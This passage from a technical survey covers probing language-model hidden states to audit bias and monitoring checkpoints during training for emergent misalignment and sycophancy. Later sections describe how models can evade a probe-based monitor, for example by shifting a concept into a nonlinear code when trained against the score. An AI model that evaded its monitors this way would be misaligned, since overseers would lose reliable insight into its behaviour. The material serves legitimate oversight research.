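For the same audit, the short formula gives a share of only 6%. At that share the true AUC is about 0.56, and the auditor would detect the signal about 28% of the time, not 80%. The formula assumes that AUC rises in proportion to the separation, which is true only when the separation is small. The paper's derivation includes this limit and also shows that the threshold stops depending on the separation once it reaches about 6. Every separation that Hai and Li measured with their sentence templates was above 8, so the formula in their abstract does not fit their main measurements.

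The difference is large when the auditor uses the formula to plan a test. These are the numbers of test texts needed at a separation of 8, with 5% false alarms and 80% power:

| Texts that name a group | Highest possible AUC | Texts needed, purity law | Texts needed, short formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.754 | 33 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 880 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.510 | 21,000 | 4,000 |

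For subtler signals the two methods agree. At a separation of 0.5 with 30% of texts marked, both give a little under 1,200.

All these numbers are minimums, because they assume the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed a share of marked texts 2 to 2.5 times as high. Hai and Li also calculated the AUC by splitting the same texts into training and test sets in five different ways, and found that treating the five results as independent produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time, instead of 5%. They corrected this by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed.

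If a test has too few texts, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. A test with enough texts supports a more limited conclusion, such as "no linear signal with a separation of at least 0.5". An auditor who knows which texts are marked can also test only those, and about 110 would be enough at a separation of 0.5.

### Concepts that one direction cannot capture

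More texts will not help a linear probe if no single direction separates the groups it is meant to distinguish. Suppose a model arranges the months in a circle, with June at (0, 1), September at (−1, 0), December at (0, −1) and March at (1, 0). An auditor wants to know whether it distinguishes the months of the solstices (June and December) from those of the equinoxes (March and September). Both pairs average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and every direction gives an AUC of 0.5. But a nonlinear function can separate the pairs, since the square of the second coordinate minus the square of the first is 1 for the solstice months and −1 for the equinox months.

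*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found such curves in real models for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, including weekdays, colours and temperature. (A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.) When the researchers steered hidden states along these curves, the colours and temperatures that the models described changed smoothly, so the curves are connected to what the models do.

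Curvature can also weaken a signal that a linear probe finds. Two points on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1 are 3.14 apart along the circle but only 2 apart in a straight line, and a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest possible AUC is about 0.92, compared with 0.99 if the curve were flattened out. Hai and Li simulated spheres with noise in every direction and found that neither nonlinear probes nor a method given the sphere's exact position could recover this loss.

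On the language models, the nonlinear probes mostly did worse than the linear ones, because flexible probes need more data. A small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only 4 of 72 settings. But all these tests used explicit words such as "man" and "woman", which linear probes detect easily, so they do not show that nonlinear probes are useless for concepts like the months.

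A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, as the control tasks showed and as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns. A compromise is to use several linear probes, each for one part of the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) did this for a model's estimate of the mean of a normal distribution, with probes for values from 300 to 700. Probes for nearby values had similar directions, as expected if they follow a continuous curve.

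These methods still require the auditor to name the concept. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) adapts a computer vision method to look for curved concepts in the hidden states of individual tokens. It also introduces a score for comparing concepts across layers or models without first matching them up.

No probe can prove that information is absent, because a system can use information that an observer cannot read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way could use an applicant's race at every step while its internal states looked like noise to anyone without the key. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and nothing suggests that language models learn it.

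### Do internal scores predict bias in use?

Researchers have compared internal bias scores with bias in applications since before large language models. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) measured bias in fixed word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test. They made the embeddings more or less biased, then trained systems on them for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech in English or Spanish.

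A study of hundreds of trained systems found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and the systems' performance gap between groups. Some correlations were negative. The clearest positive correlation was for pronouns with word2vec embeddings, where both tests concerned gender and careers. The study recommended measuring bias in the application itself.

Later work suggests that mismatched tests explain part of this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun system but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the internal score was zero, the pronoun system's accuracy measure still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took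 an internal score that had correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same dataset, and measured it on a different one. The score then explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

Hai and Li propose that the link is also weak because internal tests usually name a group in every text, whereas few texts in real use do. A signal that is obvious in the test may therefore rarely arise in the application. This fits the stronger results for pronouns, since every sentence in that test contained "he" or "she". But the pronoun test also matched the internal test most closely in subject matter, and Hai and Li did not measure bias in any application. Varying the share of texts that name a group within one application would separate the two explanations.

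The evidence for newer models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding weak correlations when developers fine-tune a model and stronger ones when they only prompt it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models using only prompts. It measured how strongly each model associated 40 occupations with men or women, first from the next words the model predicted and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two measures correlated at 0.94 or more in every model.

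Both of those measurements use outputs, so they do not show that hidden states predict behaviour. A high correlation also does not show how large the bias is. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers switched to prompts without examples, although the same occupations leaned the same way.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether the status a model associates with a surname predicts its decisions about people. Eight recent models estimated the social status of people with Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. The probability of high status that Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common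 ones, but the surname had almost no effect on its scores.

Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the effect on decisions had a correlation of 0.201 (p = 0.633). With only eight models, the test was underpowered, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for individual models are more informative. Abdullah X decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.10 standard deviations would be too small to matter, then tested whether each model's effect was within that limit. Five models passed, and the other three results were imprecise or close to the limit.

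These applications gave each candidate's relevant qualifications, and the main prompts said how to weigh them, so the surname could have little influence. Associations may have more influence when there is less evidence. They did predict choices in Jia and colleagues' medical tasks.

This study also measured associations through outputs, so it does not settle the question about hidden states. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) found that internal changes correlated with behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks tested. But it created those changes by fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data and blending the results, which probably makes them larger and more consistent than the differences an auditor would find between ordinary models. A stronger test would read the hidden states for the same applications that the models decide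 on, in enough models to detect a moderate correlation. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 30 models.

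## Following representations through training to catch merging early

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An auditor can repeat the same internal measurements on each checkpoint and might notice two concepts merging before the model starts to confuse them in its answers. Changing the training run at that point is usually easier than repairing the finished model.

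### What counts as an early warning

An internal measure gives early warning only if its value at one checkpoint predicts a later change in outputs better than the outputs at that checkpoint do. Suppose a model makes biased decisions in 2% of tests at step 100, 4% at step 200 and 12% at step 300. A probe score that jumps at step 200 comes before the rise to 12%, but the rate of biased decisions has already doubled by then. A graded score often rises before outputs cross a fixed threshold such as 10%, so the fair comparison is with a graded output measure, such as the logit margin. The internal measure must also stay low in runs where no bias follows.

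A model's internal representations do not always change before its behavior does. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the AUC of a probe for one kind of arithmetic error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no detectable trend. Conversely, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found features that kept becoming more abstract after accuracy had stopped rising.

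### Comparing checkpoints whose coordinates differ

Training can rotate a model's hidden states without changing how they relate to one another. Suppose all the states rotate by a quarter turn, which moves the state for one sentence from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). Its projection onto the fixed direction (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to −0.8, but its similarity to the other states stays the same.

As with different layers, the auditor can re-estimate a pair of concept directions at every checkpoint and track the cosine between them, which stays the same if the whole representation space rotates. Comparing a concept's position between two models requires a shared coordinate system, and there are three main ways to get one.

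A sentence's relative representation is the list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of anchor sentences. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sentence above has the relative representation (0.6, 0.8). The quarter turn moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8).

Procrustes alignment instead finds the rotation or reflection that brings one model's states as close as possible to the other's:

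$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|X_a W - X_b\|.$$

Corresponding rows of $X_a$ and $X_b$ hold the two models' states for the same word. A close fit on these words does not guarantee a close fit on others, so the comparison should use words left out of the fit.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, used this method to test whether learning a second language changes how a model relates English concepts, such as whether "wedding dress" lies nearer to "red" or "white". They trained 40 small models with the same architecture and recipe, aligned pairs of them on 3,000 common words, and compared 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts. In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other on average, though some of the estimates were imprecise. The difference was already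 present at the first checkpoint, after 500 of 3,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test the models' outputs, so the early difference may not predict behaviour. Their comparison between seeds is worth copying because two training runs always differ somewhat by chance.

The third way is to train a crosscoder on many checkpoints at once. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint then indicates when the feature forms, and the cosine between two features' directions could show when they begin to overlap.

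### A bias score relative to a reference model

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* measures how far fine-tuning moves a social group towards negative ideas. For each group it uses 50 neutral sentences, such as "[group] go to the park", along with 100 positive sentences, 100 negative ones and 1,000 anchors. The bias of one model is

$$B = \text{mean distance to negative} - \text{mean distance to positive},$$

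where the distances are between relative representations. The score is the shift from the original model to the fine-tuned one:

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{fine-tuned}} - B_{\text{original}}.$$

Suppose a group's sentences are at a distance of 0.60 from the negative sentences and 0.50 from the positive ones in the original model, so $B$ is 0.10. After fine-tuning, the group is closer to the negative sentences (0.52) and further from the positive ones (0.55), so $B$ is −0.03 and $\Delta B$ is −0.13.

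To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models once on harmless examples and once on a mixture that was half harmful. The two versions and five blends of their weights formed a series of seven models of increasing harmfulness. The researchers used both full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In 15 of 18 settings across three benchmarks, $\Delta B$ fell significantly as biased or toxic output rose. The correlation was strongest in Llama on a stereotype benchmark (−0.84) and close to zero in Gemma with LoRA on a benchmark of harmful responses (−0.04). When used to detect models that had become more biased, the score had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.99.

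Each setting has at least 63 data points, one for each group in each model, but they come from only seven models blended from two, so the correlations are weaker evidence than that many independent points would provide. A cruder measure of how much the hidden states had changed in any direction did nearly as well as $\Delta B$ for Llama on the harmful-response benchmark (0.67 against 0.68, ignoring signs). It did much worse on the stereotype benchmark (0.54 against 0.84), which is better evidence that the direction of the shift matters.

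The size of $\Delta B$ is also easy to misread. In Llama, the harmless fine-tuning moved it by 0.291 on average and the half-harmful fine-tuning by −0.051. An auditor looking for a large shift in either direction would have flagged the harmless model.

The blended models are not successive checkpoints of one training run, and the researchers compared each model's $\Delta B$ with its current outputs. The study therefore supports $\Delta B$ as a fast detector, which takes about 3 minutes per model compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the benchmarks. The researchers suggest using it to decide when to stop training, but they did not test whether it gives early warning.

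### When concepts form during pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. Many features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and more complex ones tended to peak later (r = 0.31). A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, so a direction found before that step would be useless later.

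*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an internal signal that comes before the output. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. One reason for such gaps is that the output vectors, which turn hidden states into word scores, are still developing. When He and colleagues made only these vectors learn faster in small models, a similar gap closed sooner.

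This lag occurs mostly at the start of pretraining. In Pythia, the output vectors reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through, and outputs later catch up with the probe on several tasks. The probe's earlier detection is also little evidence of how often it raises false alarms, because probes can read information that a model never uses.

Studies disagree about when steering towards a concept first affects a model's outputs. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that steering CrystalCoder towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable even later. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo-3 could be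 steered towards traits such as "evil" after only 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the final aligned model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. She and colleagues multiplied their directions by the same number at every checkpoint, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled theirs to the size of the hidden states, which changes a great deal during pretraining. A late date may therefore mean only that the directions were scaled wrongly at earlier checkpoints. For monitoring, the OLMo result means an "evil" direction alone is not a warning sign, since a model can have one from almost the beginning of training without behaving badly.

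Changes in outputs can be misleading too. For *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the translations a multilingual model produced at different points in its pretraining. Some apparent improvements came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word rather than translating better.

### Where alignment adds new biases

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* counted how often seven kinds of misleading cue made a model give up an answer it got right without the cue. The cues included a user remark such as "I think the answer is C" and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In four of five model families, the base model had less than 4% as many such failures as the aligned model. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model had more failures than the aligned model.

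Part of the difference may arise because base models got fewer questions right without the cue. OLMo-2's published training stages allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers counted only questions the model could answer without the cue. The failure rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of alignment. At that stage, the bias directions already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model.

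The base models' hidden states contained little sign of this. The researchers trained probes on those states to distinguish prompts on which the aligned models later failed from prompts on which they held firm. In the four families other than Qwen, the presence of the cue raised the probes' AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the same questions without it. An explicit suggestion from the user raised it by 0.17, but even that doesn't amount to a forecast, because the probes' labels came from the aligned models. To catch such a bias as it forms, a developer would need checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning.

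The seven biases did not merge into one general tendency to follow cues. The user's suggestion and the fake earlier answer have similar effects on behaviour, but the cosine between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. Four of the biases had closely aligned directions in Qwen, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.85, but they did not form a distinct group in Llama or OLMo. A monitor that used a single direction for all seven would therefore miss some of them.

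### Persona vectors and emergent misalignment

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, discard answers that fail to do so, and take the difference in mean activations between the two remaining sets. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used persona vectors to predict, before any fine-tuning, which data would give a model a particular trait. A person or another language model could instead read the data, so persona vectors are most useful when the data looks harmless or its effects are hard to foresee.

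Emergent misalignment is one such effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Two other teams later found directions that seem to represent this misaligned behaviour. Models fine-tuned on different data appear to share these directions. If a model's representations of "insecure" and "harmful to people" overlap, we would expect training on one to shift the other.

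However, a shared direction does not always measure misalignment reliably. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that LoRA on insecure code moved the hidden states of Qwen2.5 models towards the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning moved them away from it by similar amounts whether the code was insecure or secure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that steering away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. That result comes from one seed per condition and one kind of medical data, but it suggests that a lower persona score does not necessarily mean a safer model.

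The behaviour can also depend on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in response length.

### A direct test of timing

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor could warn of emergent misalignment. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps of LoRA training, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average hidden state had moved along each direction. They trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They then tested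 the predictors on three datasets not used to train them, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64. The monitor also did more than detect that training had changed the model. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the same models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the hidden states 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high.

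The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the outputs crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The lead averaged 0.4 steps overall and 3.3 steps on risky financial advice, which implies that on the other dangerous dataset the alarm came an average of about 2.5 steps late.

Part of the reason may be that Nghiem and colleagues trained their predictors to estimate current misalignment. A fairer test of forecasting would train them to predict the misalignment rate at the next checkpoint and compare them with a forecast based on recent outputs. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, which hints that this could work.

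Testing a model's outputs frequently during training is a strong alternative to monitoring its internal representations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps and found that, on average, they did 93% of their learning on the intended task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. For now, the main advantage of internal monitoring is that frequent checks take less compute.

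### When the score becomes a target

If a bias score is easy to compute, a developer may be tempted to train the model to lower it. The score then stops being good evidence, because the model can lower it without becoming less biased. Suppose a monitor measures bias along the direction (1, 0), and a biased state lies at (3, 0). Training could move that state to (0, 3), where the bias score is 0, while later layers learn to use the second coordinate instead.

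Fitting a new probe would find the bias again in this case, but *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found that when researchers refit the direction often during training, the concept moves into a nonlinear code. Linear probes miss the concept in such a code, as they do when the months are arranged in a circle. Quadratic probes, which can use products of two numbers in the hidden state, recovered it. According to the paper, an intervention that is harmless in a short run can also make its own monitor fail in a longer one.

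Models do not always learn to evade a probe during training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), models remained easy to monitor after training on preferences between answers, but partly evaded the probe after supervised fine-tuning. Newly trained probes consistently recovered high accuracy. The study could not establish whether the preference-trained models had stopped representing toxic content or had only stopped writing it.

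Choosing among checkpoints creates a weaker form of the same pressure. If 50 checkpoints are equally biased and their scores differ only through independent noise, the best-scoring one will typically look about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its score therefore needs a separate measurement to judge its bias.

### A monitoring routine

None of the studies above followed two named concepts as they merged and then tested whether the merge predicted confused answers. The routine below is therefore a way to both test and use internal monitoring.

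1. **Fix the measurements before training.** Choose the concept pairs, crossed texts, token and layer, and decide which later change in outputs would count as harm.
2. **Run harmless baselines.** Fine-tune the same starting model on harmless data from the same domain, with the same method, number of steps and typical answer length. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses such a comparison to cancel changes that any fine-tuning in that domain would cause. Different seeds alone are not enough. In Llama, $\Delta B$ varied by only 0.003 between seeds, but harmless training moved it by 0.291.
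3. **Measure outputs at the same checkpoints.** Record the cosine between the two concepts and any shift score, along with the logit margin and a short output test.
4. **Set the alarm for the whole run.** A 1% false-alarm rate per checkpoint gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent checkpoints. Instead, record the most worrying score that each harmless run reaches at any point. If there are 19 such runs, a comparable new harmless run has a 5% chance of exceeding them all.
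5. **Use an alarm to trigger full output tests.** Pause the run if they confirm the problem. Run them occasionally without an alarm as well, because the monitor may miss something.
6. **Recalibrate when the setting changes.** The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until they refitted it on that model, after which it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.
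7. **Keep one measure in reserve.** Use different texts and a different kind of probe, and never use this measure for training or for choosing a checkpoint.
8. **Score the forecasts afterwards.** Record how early each alarm came and how many were false, then compare them with forecasts from the outputs alone. If the internal measure adds neither accuracy nor speed, spend the effort on more frequent output tests.
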